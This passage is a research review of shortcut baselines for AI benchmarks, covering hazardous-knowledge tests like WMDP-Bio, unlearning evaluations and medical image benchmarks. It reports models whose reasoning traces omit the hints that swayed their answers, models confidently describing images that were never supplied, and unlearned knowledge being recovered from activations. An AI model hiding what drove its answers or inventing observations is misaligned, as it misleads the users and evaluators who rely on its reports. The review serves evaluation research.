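These checks would catch a trace that had nothing to do with the answer, but might miss one that left something out. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) inserted hints into 498 exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on which of 12 openly available reasoning models was tested. Earlier work had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The measurement is uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

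The two results are compatible. A model that sees only the options has little to write about except an obvious oddity, such as a banana among scientific aims. It can much more easily leave out a slight preference for the more familiar option and give a respectable reason for the same choice. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence", which seems right. A mention of a shallow cue is good reason to inspect the item, but sound scientific reasoning in a trace doesn't prove that the model needed it to choose the answer.

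The researchers also sorted traces for the same items with the question restored. The models still recalled facts, eliminated options and spotted patterns, and their shallow remarks mostly came after they had solved the problem. A more direct test of how models handle the whole item would keep the options and rewrite the question so that a different option becomes correct, much as Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises.

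### More options, harder options and filtered items

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on 15 tests. ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical knowledge) were the easiest to answer from the options alone, and every model did significantly better than chance on all three. Tests that began as free-answer questions and had options added later were harder to answer this way.

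Even the weakest reasoning model that Raman and colleagues tested beat every non-reasoning model at this. However, the models they compared also differ in training and general ability. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, who found that reasoning often adds little, mostly switched it on and off within the same model, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

A popular remedy is to add more and harder wrong options. MMLU-Pro does this to MMLU, going from four options to ten. To compare the two fairly, Raman and colleagues rescaled each choices-only score for a test with k options:

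rescaled score = (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1)

On the rescaled score, guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. The small model that Chandak and colleagues prompted with only MMLU-Pro's options scored 23%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. With ten options, however, the rescaled score is (10 × 0.23 − 1) / 9, or about 0.14, which is equivalent to 36% with four options.

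On this scale, most models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, so the harder options helped limit answering from the options alone. But non-reasoning models still typically scored between 0.05 and 0.10 on MMLU-Pro, and two of them did better there than on MMLU. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

The extra options can also be bad. *BenchMarker*, the toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, estimated that the share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and that the share with a supposedly wrong option that was actually right rose from 10% to 22%. In one item of the second kind, the correct answer is that an atomic number changes by "zero", and a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option.

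Raman and colleagues also tried replacing one option in each item with "none of the above", which was correct a quarter of the time on four-option tests. This cut the reasoning models' choices-only lead over the other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. But the reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the items as trick questions. Some of the drop therefore reflects their overuse of that option rather than the loss of a clue.

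The most obvious remedy is to delete the items that a model can answer without seeing the question. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of each judges' question in eight random orders and removed every item it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% under the same conditions.

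Ovcharov then checked whether a bias toward one answer position could explain such scores. It explained most of the apparent leak for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 29.2% on the filtered items. The model answered A to 92% of them, and because A was correct slightly more often than the other letters, that alone would have given it 28.7%. After a similar correction, GPT-5.6 still had an excess of 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 24.0, while most of the 18 models tested had almost none. One model may therefore be able to answer from the options alone on a test where another cannot, so testers need to repeat the baseline whenever they test a stronger model.

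On LEXam, another law exam, models scored at chance without the questions because the options are phrases such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements they refer to in the question.

### BenchMarker's two-part rule

BenchMarker flags an item only if models pick the right option but guess the wrong question. It takes a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5 judges whether each guessed question matches the real one. On 271 items that people had also judged, its verdicts matched theirs 82% of the time. Calling every item sound would have matched 64% of the time.

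The second condition makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The models answered 83% of its items from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. It flagged 12% of MMLU items and 31% of HellaSwag items.

The 6% is probably too low. Raman and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Turner and Kurzeja in which a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without reading the questions. Such a tree does not infer anything about misconceptions. If an item contains a shallow cue but its question is also easy to guess, BenchMarker will clear it. A model might even use the cue to choose the answer and then work out the right question, which is easier to guess once the answer is known.

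The rule can also err in the other direction. Suppose three options are false statements about animals and the fourth is true. A model with some knowledge of biology will pick the true one, even if it can't infer the question. BenchMarker would flag the item as having a shortcut, even though the model used knowledge of the subject.

When ten models saw the questions, they averaged 73% on the flagged items and 77% on the others across 12 tests. Removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. If shortcuts were greatly inflating ordinary scores, we would expect a higher average on the flagged items, unless those items were also harder. The flags are therefore a good way to choose items for human review, but a poor basis for subtracting points from a model's score.

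### Choices-only scores as a sign of contamination

A model that has seen a test during training may recognise a set of options and remember which one was correct. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, argue that this contamination is the main reason for high choices-only scores. They tested 17 openly available models on six tests, and some scored very high from the options alone. InternLM-2.5-7B, for instance, scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the passages and 89.2% with them, a partial-input share of 78%.

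Shuffling the options hardly changed the scores, so their order did not explain the results. When the researchers kept each correct answer but replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other items, Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They took this as a sign that models remember particular combinations of options. But replacing the wrong options also makes it harder to infer the question or see what the options have in common, so a model that had never seen the test might do worse too.

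Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 15 MMLU subjects, then measured its choices-only scores on those subjects and on 15 others. Its score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the subjects it had trained on, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the others. The smaller rise may have come from learning general habits of MMLU's question writers. Contamination can produce a high choices-only score, and here it had a much larger effect than any such habits.

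Cao and colleagues turned this into a detector that shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item as contaminated if the model finds the answer at least twice. It caught 85% of the contaminated items, and 76% of the items it flagged were contaminated. However, all the contaminated items came from HellaSwag and all the clean ones from MMLU. A model trained on 5,000 HellaSwag items might learn to spot HellaSwag's correct answers in general, and the detector would then flag HellaSwag items the model had never seen. A fair trial would need unseen HellaSwag items as its clean items.

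A high score is not enough to show contamination, though contamination can cause one. Ovcharov looked for signs that models had memorised the judges' exam, which is public, and found none that would explain their scores. A low score does not rule out contamination either. A model may recall a memorised item only when it sees the question. It may also have memorised an item without using that memory to answer, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

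BenchMarker checks for contamination separately, by searching the web for each question with its answer. It found 47% of TruthfulQA online but almost none of HellaSwag, although models score very well on HellaSwag from the options alone. HellaSwag could still be contaminated, because the search misses many items and developers can obtain test files that no search engine lists. But the result is a reason to treat contamination as only one possible cause of a high choices-only score, alongside shallow cues and questions inferred from the options, and to test for it by other means.

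## Hazardous-knowledge questions answered from the options alone

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests for hazardous knowledge with four-option questions in the format of MMLU. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. (Some older sources give a total of 4,157, the figure in the Center for AI Safety's first announcement of the benchmark.) In 2025, researchers gave three models only the answer options from the biology part, WMDP-Bio, and all three answered more than half of the questions correctly.

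### What WMDP asks and who uses it

A public list of questions about making weapons would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues asked instead about knowledge that leads to, borders on or is a component of hazardous knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after training meant to remove their hazardous knowledge. The researchers took this as a sign that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge. But the private questions came from the same writing process, so they probably contain the same artifacts, and that alone could make the scores similar.

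Researchers use WMDP to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Researchers also use WMDP to test *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. A successful method should lower the WMDP score to chance, 25%, without lowering scores on general tests.

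By 2026, WMDP was more useful for research on safeguards than for measuring hazardous knowledge. AI companies have used parts of it in their biology evaluations, but Ho and Berg consider it much less informative than newer tests because it covers hazardous knowledge "in textbook-like fashion". It is also fairly easy, and Yi-34B, an openly available model, scored 76.3% on the biology part in 2024. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative and that recent gains have come mostly on the difficult ones. WMDP remains a convenient public test for safeguards research, and the *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a British government library of ready-to-run evaluations, lists it under safeguards.

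### Early signs of a leak

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) came across the problem in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They wanted to remove biology knowledge from gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, so they first needed to find out which of its correct answers reflected knowledge. It got 560 of the 1,273 biology items right (44.0%), but some of those must have been right by chance.

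To exclude items the model got right by luck, they put each item's four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the items it answered correctly every time. A model that guessed at random or favored the letter B would almost never manage this. Only 172 items passed.

Without the questions, the model still chose the right option in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172 items (23%), and in at least 20 orders for 72 (42%). Reordering the options cannot expose a clue in an option's wording, because the clue moves with the option.

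Farrell and colleagues found two such clues. The longest option is correct in 42% of the biology items, so always picking it would score almost as well as gemma-2b-it did when given the questions. Options such as "All of the above" or "Both A and B" are also usually correct when they appear. The model tended to choose these regardless of the other options, even when reordering had put "All of the above" first, where it makes no sense.

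### Three larger models without the questions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant of hazardous biology if its developers removed the subject from its training data. They knew that WMDP-Bio was easy to game, since by their count always picking the longest option scores 46%. That is slightly more than Farrell and colleagues found, perhaps because the two groups measured length or settled ties differently.

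So they ran a choices-only baseline with three openly available models. In the table below, the choices-only scores are theirs, and the other two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Choices-only score | Lowest possible partial-input share | Choices-only score after removing the shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.67% | 40% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.38% | 35% | 28.7% |
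| OLMo 2 32B | 50.12% | 33% | 26.8% |

The shares in the table are lower bounds because they assume a perfect full-input score. Even so, each model keeps at least a third of its above-chance score without the questions.

Contamination is unlikely to be the main cause. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, and WMDP came out in March 2024, yet Llama 3.3 scored highest of the three. Its training data may well include the scientific papers behind the questions, but in that case its score would reflect knowledge of biology rather than memorized test questions.

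All three models chose the right option on 405 of the 1,273 items, or 31.81%. O'Brien and colleagues do not compare this overlap with what chance would produce, but the comparison is easy to make. Three models guessing at random would all be right on

(1/4)³ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

of the items, or about 20. If the models instead had their actual scores but succeeded on unrelated items, they would all be right on

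0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 ≈ 14%

or about 179 items.

At the other extreme, suppose the options give the answer away completely on some items and reveal nothing on the rest. For the models to average 52%, about 36% of the items would have to be giveaways, and all three models would be right on about 37% of the test. The actual figure of 32% is much closer to this than to 14%, so the leak is concentrated in particular items that all three models can answer. This overlap doesn't show whether those items contain shallow clues or options that a biologist could choose between, because models trained on similar text share both knowledge and guessing tricks.

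O'Brien and colleagues called the 405 items shortcut-exploitable and removed them, leaving a subset of 868 called WMDP-Bio Robust. Without the questions, two of the three models score close to chance on this subset, while Llama 3.3 is still more than eight points above chance (last column of the table). These figures make the subset look more robust than it is, because removing every item that all three models got right was bound to lower their scores. "Robust" refers only to these three models, and another model might do better on the remaining items, as GPT-5.6 did on the judges' exam that Ovcharov had filtered using Claude Haiku.

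### Training a model without the biology

For their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One was trained on unfiltered text. For another, a strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed between 8% and 9.4% of the documents at each stage of training. A weak filter did the same in the first and longest stage, but in the second stage a classifier reviewed the documents the list had caught and let some back in.

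They tested the finished models on WMDP-Bio with the questions in view:

| Training data | All 1,273 items | 405 shortcut items | 868 robust items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

(The strong filter's overall score does not quite match its parts, which imply about 39.3%.)

The strong filter, which removed biology, cut the score on the shortcut items by 24 points and the score on the robust items by only 8.5. If the shortcut items needed no biology, the filter should barely have affected their score.

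Part of the explanation is that the model's score on the shortcut items had further to fall. Without filtering, it scored 48.3 points above chance on them and 18.2 points above chance on the robust ones. The strong filter removed similar proportions of these margins, 50% on the shortcut items and 47% on the robust ones. The weak filter removed 34% and 51%, which fits better with the idea that some of the score on shortcut items did not depend on biology. But each row of the table comes from a single trained model, so the difference between the two filters supports only tentative conclusions.

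Filtering also lowered scores on the shortcut items, possibly because it removed examples of multiple-choice questions and left the models less practised at the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, from which they had first filtered out the relevant biology. Both models gained about two points on the robust items, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points, so lack of practice does not explain that gap.

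The researchers report this test only for the robust items, so it leaves the question open for the shortcut items. MMLU has the same format, and some of its questions can also be answered from the options alone, so a model that had become worse at exploiting options in general should have lost ground there too. The weakly filtered model scored 44.74% on MMLU, only about one point below the unfiltered model's 45.70%, while the same filter lowered its score on the shortcut items by 16.5 points. A general loss of the ability to exploit options therefore seems a poor explanation for the drop on those items.

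The most likely explanation is that knowing biology helps with the shortcut items. Three larger models could answer them from the options alone, but the smaller model also had the questions and may have answered many of them from what it had learned. The larger models may also have used biology to choose between the options or to work out the missing question. The list of filtered terms was broad enough to affect this background knowledge, since it included "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells" as well as the names of viruses.

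Some of the score may still come from shallow clues. After strong filtering, the model scored 24 points above chance on the shortcut items and 10 points above chance on the robust ones. It could have gained the extra points by picking long options, or the shortcut items could ask about better-known biology that survived the filter.

A direct test would give the filtered and unfiltered models the 405 sets of options without the questions. If filtering lowered the choices-only score, the clues would depend at least partly on biology, but not if the score stayed the same. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run this test without training new models. *BenchMarker*'s rule, which also checks whether a model can infer the hidden question, could help sort the items, but its audit of 12 benchmarks did not include WMDP.

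### Claims that a model has lost its knowledge

Artifacts make it harder to judge both how much knowledge a safeguard has removed and how much is left. The strongly filtered model scored 12.9 points lower than the unfiltered one on the full test and 8.5 points lower on the robust items, so the full test makes the filter look more powerful. It also makes the filtered model look more knowledgeable, because that model scored 39.9% on the full test and 34.7% on the robust items. Someone who knew no biology would score higher than the filtered model on the full test by always picking the longest option.

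A score at chance is harder to interpret than it looks. Li and colleagues developed CUT, an unlearning method and forerunner of the widely used RMU. CUT lowered the score of the openly available model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cyber questions. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The Center for AI Safety presented results like these as evidence that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge altogether.

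A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology should still be able to identify the longest option. If Zephyr-7B had been using such clues, losing that knowledge alone would have left it somewhat above chance. The drop to 29.3% suggests that CUT also disrupted its ability to use the options.

Farrell and colleagues saw something like this in gemma-2b-it. After they applied RMU, the model answered A to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. A model that keeps giving the same letter will score near chance however much it knows. They also cite work by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who cancelled a single direction in the model's internal activations and recovered a significant fraction of the knowledge that RMU had supposedly removed. Some of that knowledge was evidently still there despite the low test score.

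Guessable items can also make unlearning look *less* successful than it was. To check whether knowledge is gone, researchers often retrain the model on other facts from the same field and test it again. The retraining does not teach the tested facts, so if the score recovers, they infer that the model never lost them. This inference fails if the model can guess the answers.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, suspected that models were answering WMDP's cyber questions from the options alone. They gave a Claude model the questions, with a measure of how much each one's score had recovered after retraining, and asked it to look for patterns in the text. It suggested that the correct answers to the questions that recovered were often the most detailed and specific options. When the researchers checked the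 lengths, the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where retraining had raised the score (52%) and in one of the other seven (14%). These numbers are much too small to establish the pattern.

One of their examples is harmless and shows a different kind of clue. LibFuzzer is a tool that looks for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. The question asks what its "-max_len" setting does, and the options are that it sets

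- the maximum length of a test input
- the maximum number of jobs to run
- the maximum number of changes to each input
- the maximum time for each run.

Someone who has never heard of LibFuzzer can guess that "len" stands for "length" and pick the first option. Always choosing the longest option would fail, because the correct one is the shortest in the original wording. A choices-only baseline could easily miss the problem too, because the clue is a match between the question and the correct option, much like the word overlap between paired sentences in McCoy and colleagues' inference tests.

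Retraining a model on other cyber facts could restore its ability to make this kind of guess without restoring any knowledge of LibFuzzer. Sondej and Yang therefore think their method may have removed more knowledge than their scores show. This explanation is plausible but also convenient for them, and 28 questions are too few to confirm it.

### Scoring each answer separately

O'Brien and colleagues made a second version of WMDP-Bio in which the model never sees the options side by side. It is a *cloze* test, which means that the model has to complete a text. The researchers give the model the question followed by one of the four answers and record how probable the model finds that answer. They repeat this for the other three and count whichever answer gets the highest score as the model's choice. For an answer made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the score is

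[log P(t₁ | question) + log P(t₂ | question, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)] / n

Each extra token makes a text less probable, so short answers would have an unfair advantage without the division by n. Chance accuracy is still 25%.

Some questions make no sense in this form because they refer to a list of options that isn't shown. Examples are questions with "All of the above" as an option and questions that ask which of the following is the most effective. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find such questions and excluded 197 of them, leaving 1,076. This also removed the "All of the above" clue that Farrell and colleagues had noticed.

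The filtered models still scored well above chance on the robust multiple-choice items, but at about chance on the cloze version. The format also changed whether filtering looked better than *circuit breaking*, another safeguard, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the robust multiple-choice items, and filtering did slightly better on the cloze version.

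Two further results suggest that multiple-choice scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. In one, O'Brien and colleagues altered the filtered models' internal activations so that the models answered a small set of practice questions correctly. This raised their scores on other multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. Facts that a model had never learned should not appear in either format, so the researchers suspect that the alteration triggered general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

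In the other experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to reduce their knowledge further. The training often raised their scores instead. False documents should not teach true facts, and the researchers suspect that the text's resemblance to real biology writing helped the models exploit clues in the tests. They did not directly test this suspicion or the earlier one.

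The cloze version also has weaknesses. It would not remove a clue like the one in the LibFuzzer question, because "length" is a likely word after "max_len" whether or not the other options are visible. It is also a harder test, so a small model may score at chance on facts it could have recognised in a list. Like free-answer scores, cloze scores do not belong in the partial-input share. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that answer format also affects how often models refuse to answer, so a model that gives no answer to an open-ended version of a WMDP question may still be able to answer it.

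## Biology questions asked without the image, protocol or data

WMDP's questions are plain text, but many biology tests pair the question with material such as a microscope image, a laboratory protocol or a set of measurements. These tests are meant to measure whether a model can read the image, find the fault in the protocol or analyse the data. A question-only baseline gives the model the question without this material.

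Around the time researchers found the leaks in SNLI, Yash Goyal and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem in questions about images, and Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton (2018) studied it in reading comprehension. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) summarizes this early work as showing that models could often answer without the image or the passage. Recent models can draw on far more knowledge of medicine and biology when they guess.

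### Medical and scientific questions without the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It used three general benchmarks of image and video understanding and three medical or biological ones: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions). It removed the images but left the prompts unchanged, so the models were still instructed to answer from an image.

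On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. On individual benchmarks, they kept 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

The models often didn't object that the image was missing, so a model's description of an image is poor evidence that it used one. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that did not exist, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The rate was 90–100% for most models when Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide that was not attached, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail.

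The 70–80% figure is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, and it does not correct for chance. VQA-RAD's questions are all yes-or-no, so random guessing would score about 50%. If a model scored 75% with the images and 50% without them, the ratio would be 67%, even though the model did no better than chance without the images.

Asadi and colleagues give enough detail about three of the benchmarks to calculate the partial-input share as well. They describe MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM as having five options per question and MMMU-Pro, a general university-level test, as having four, so chance in the table is 20% for the first two and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

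| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Partial-input share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
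| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The average ratio in the table is 63%, and the average share is 47%. That is still a large leak, especially for MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. But the table contradicts one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy images added in every pairing. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 32% without images, and the images added about 37 points. The claim also fails, by a smaller margin, for the same model on MedXpertQA-MM.

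Asadi and colleagues also trained a baseline, much as the 2018 studies of SNLI had. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, without any X-rays. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test in its original training.

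Unlike the small model, the radiologists had presumably not trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. The result shows how much the wording and structure of the questions reveal about the answers. It is not evidence about whether the small model can read an X-ray. Most biosecurity tests have only a few hundred questions, far too few for this kind of training.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

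To find questions that can be answered without the image, testers commonly tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without mentioning that it was missing, using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The model scored lower on all three when told to guess. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it scored lower when told to guess in 23, higher in five, and the same in two.

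They suggest that a model answering as if an image were present draws on patterns it does not use when told to guess. This is possible, but the comparison covers one model, and the prompts differed in more than one way because the guessing prompt also asked for a reason for the answer.

Whatever the cause, a tester who used only the guessing prompt would have underestimated the leak. With SNLI, the risk was in not asking for a guess, because a filler sentence in place of the premise made "neutral" the correct answer to almost everything. It is therefore safest to try both wordings and report the higher score. The tester should also count replies that point out the missing image, since a model that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that guesses wrongly.

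Without the images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about those benchmarks during training.

### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to make a fair comparison possible on a leaky benchmark:

1. Run every model under comparison without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them got right.
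3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove whatever it can answer too.
4. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images.

They skipped the third step and used three models. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro.

They describe the remaining questions as those that none of the models could answer without visual input, which is fair, but many of the removed questions may have been perfectly sound. On a five-option question, the probability that at least one of three models picks the right answer by blind guessing is

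1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49%

so B-Clean would delete about half of a benchmark that had no leak at all. With four options it would delete about 58%. Adding more models makes this worse. Farrell and colleagues dealt with the same problem in WMDP by asking each question with its options in many different orders, and a similar step would help here.

On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the three models scored between 67% and 73% with the images. They had got all of these questions wrong without the images, so the images must have helped a great deal. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they scored between 15% and 23%, about what guessing would give. GPT-5.1 got about 640 MicroVQA questions right with images, but the filter kept only about 37 of those.

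This means that MicroVQA scores provide little evidence of skill at reading microscope images. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 ignored the images in the other 600 or so questions, because those may be unusually hard or some may have wrong answer keys. Asadi and colleagues also stress that the model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. But the gaps in the new rankings are only one or two points over about 400 to 500 questions, which is too little to tell the models apart.

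### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and about what went wrong in virology experiments. It is meant to test tacit knowledge, the know-how that textbooks tend to leave out. Ho and Berg consider it more informative than WMDP partly for this reason. Many of the questions include images.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, which the company used to test its open-weight model Beam. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

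A random guesser has a one-in-two chance of being right about each statement, so for a question with *k* statements,

chance level = 1/2ᵏ

Selecting statements at random gets a question fully right 6.25% of the time if it has four statements, about 3% if it has five and about 0.1% if it has ten. The chance level for the whole test is the average over its questions. A model might do slightly better by learning how many statements are usually correct, so a few fixed strategies, such as always selecting everything, are worth scoring too.

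Exact-match scoring makes lucky guesses rare, but it can also hide a leak. Suppose that a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time with the image and 70% of the time without it, and that its errors are independent. On questions with five statements, it would score

- 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% with the image
- 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% without it.

Under exact-match scoring, the partial-input share would be (17 − 3) / (59 − 3), or about 25%. If each statement were scored separately, chance would be 50% and the share would be (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 50%. The leak is the same in both cases, but exact-match scoring makes it look half as large. A baseline on this kind of test should report accuracy per statement as well as the official score.

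Of the 279 questions in the 2026 version, 172 come with images. Reflection left these out and tested Beam on the other 107. Beam scored 52%, the best of the 13 models tested scored 56.4%, and human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection warns that its results do not describe performance on the full test. The results also cannot show whether the 172 image questions need their images, and none of the work cited in this section reports a score for those questions with the images removed.

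A tester could run this check at little cost by giving a model the 172 questions and their statements once with the images, once without the images or any comment on their absence, and once without the images but with an instruction to guess. The 107 text questions have no images, so the tester could instead withhold the question and show only the statements. Some statements about laboratory practice are false for any experiment, so a virologist could reject them without reading the question.

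A high score without the images would show that these questions do not test image reading, but the model might still be using real knowledge of virology, which could be just as useful to a novice. To rule out shallow clues as the explanation, the tester would also need to give the questions, without the images, to a model with little knowledge of virology.

Parsing errors could also distort the result. The answer template in Reflection's test software contains a dollar sign, which some models copied into their answers, so the grader treated valid selections as missing. Reflection corrected for this. In a baseline run, a similar fault would make questions that models can answer without the image, protocol or data appear to require them.

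### ProtocolQA without the protocol

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks that the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024. Each question comes with a laboratory protocol with a deliberate error that the model has to troubleshoot. The public part has 108 questions, according to *LabCompiler* (2026).

Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones. They also point out that someone planning an attack could look up the correct protocol.

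A model may be able to answer a question about a protocol without reading the protocol. An invented example involves PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. PCR begins by heating the DNA to about 95°C to separate its strands, but the protocol has been altered to list 65°C. In the question, the reaction produced nothing, and one of the options is to raise the first temperature to 95°C. Anyone who knows PCR could choose that option without seeing the protocol. This would show laboratory knowledge, but not the ability to find an error in a document.

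There seems to be no published ProtocolQA score with the protocol withheld. LAB-Bench's multiple-choice prompt always includes the option "Insufficient information to answer the question", as *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) shows. Without the protocol, that is often the most sensible choice, so a cautious model would score close to zero however many clues the other options contained. The tester should therefore run the baseline both with and without this option, and calculate chance from the number of options left. With only 108 questions, a score within about eight points of a 25% chance level could easily be luck.

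*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI made an open-response version of ProtocolQA for its own tests. A model could still recognise a well-known protocol or guess a common mistake without reading closely. Like other free-answer versions, this one is not a partial-input baseline, but withholding the protocol from it would test for these shortcuts, and the score expected from chance would be close to zero.

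LABBench2, the 2026 successor to LAB-Bench, has 125 protocol questions. Their protocols are longer than LAB-Bench's, and biologists added an error to each one that would clearly spoil the result. Some of the protocols are unpublished, which makes a more informative run possible. If a model without the protocol did much better on questions about published protocols than on the others, it would probably be relying on memorized text. If it did equally well on both, it would more likely be using general knowledge of common mistakes.

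LABBench2 nearly has a built-in baseline for its questions about figures and tables. In one variant, the model receives only the question and has to find the right paper itself. A model without search tools has only the question to work from, so its score there is a question-only score. Laurent and colleagues had told the question writers to make sure that nobody could answer without the source, and the question-only score would measure how well they succeeded.

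### BixBench without the data

BixBench tests whether an AI agent can carry out a bioinformatics analysis. Its tasks come in "capsules". The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a capsule as a hypothesis or finding combined with data, analysis code, conclusions and questions. The agent is supposed to work out the answers from the data.

*CoRefine* (2026) provides the clearest comparison without data, although its subject is a method for deciding when a model should think again. It tests the method on 205 BixBench questions in multiple-choice form, using fairly small, openly available models that saw only the question and the options. The models scored 38.5% with four options, where chance is 25%. With 205 questions, this is too far above chance to be luck.

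When the researchers added "Insufficient information" as a fifth option, accuracy fell from 38.5% to 3.4%. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, chose that option in 89.5% of its attempts. *CoRefine* mostly treats this as excessive caution, but the option is usually correct when the data are missing. For example, one question asks for the p-value of an association between BCG vaccination and the severity of COVID-19, which nobody can calculate without the dataset. Including such an option in a baseline can therefore hide a leak almost completely.

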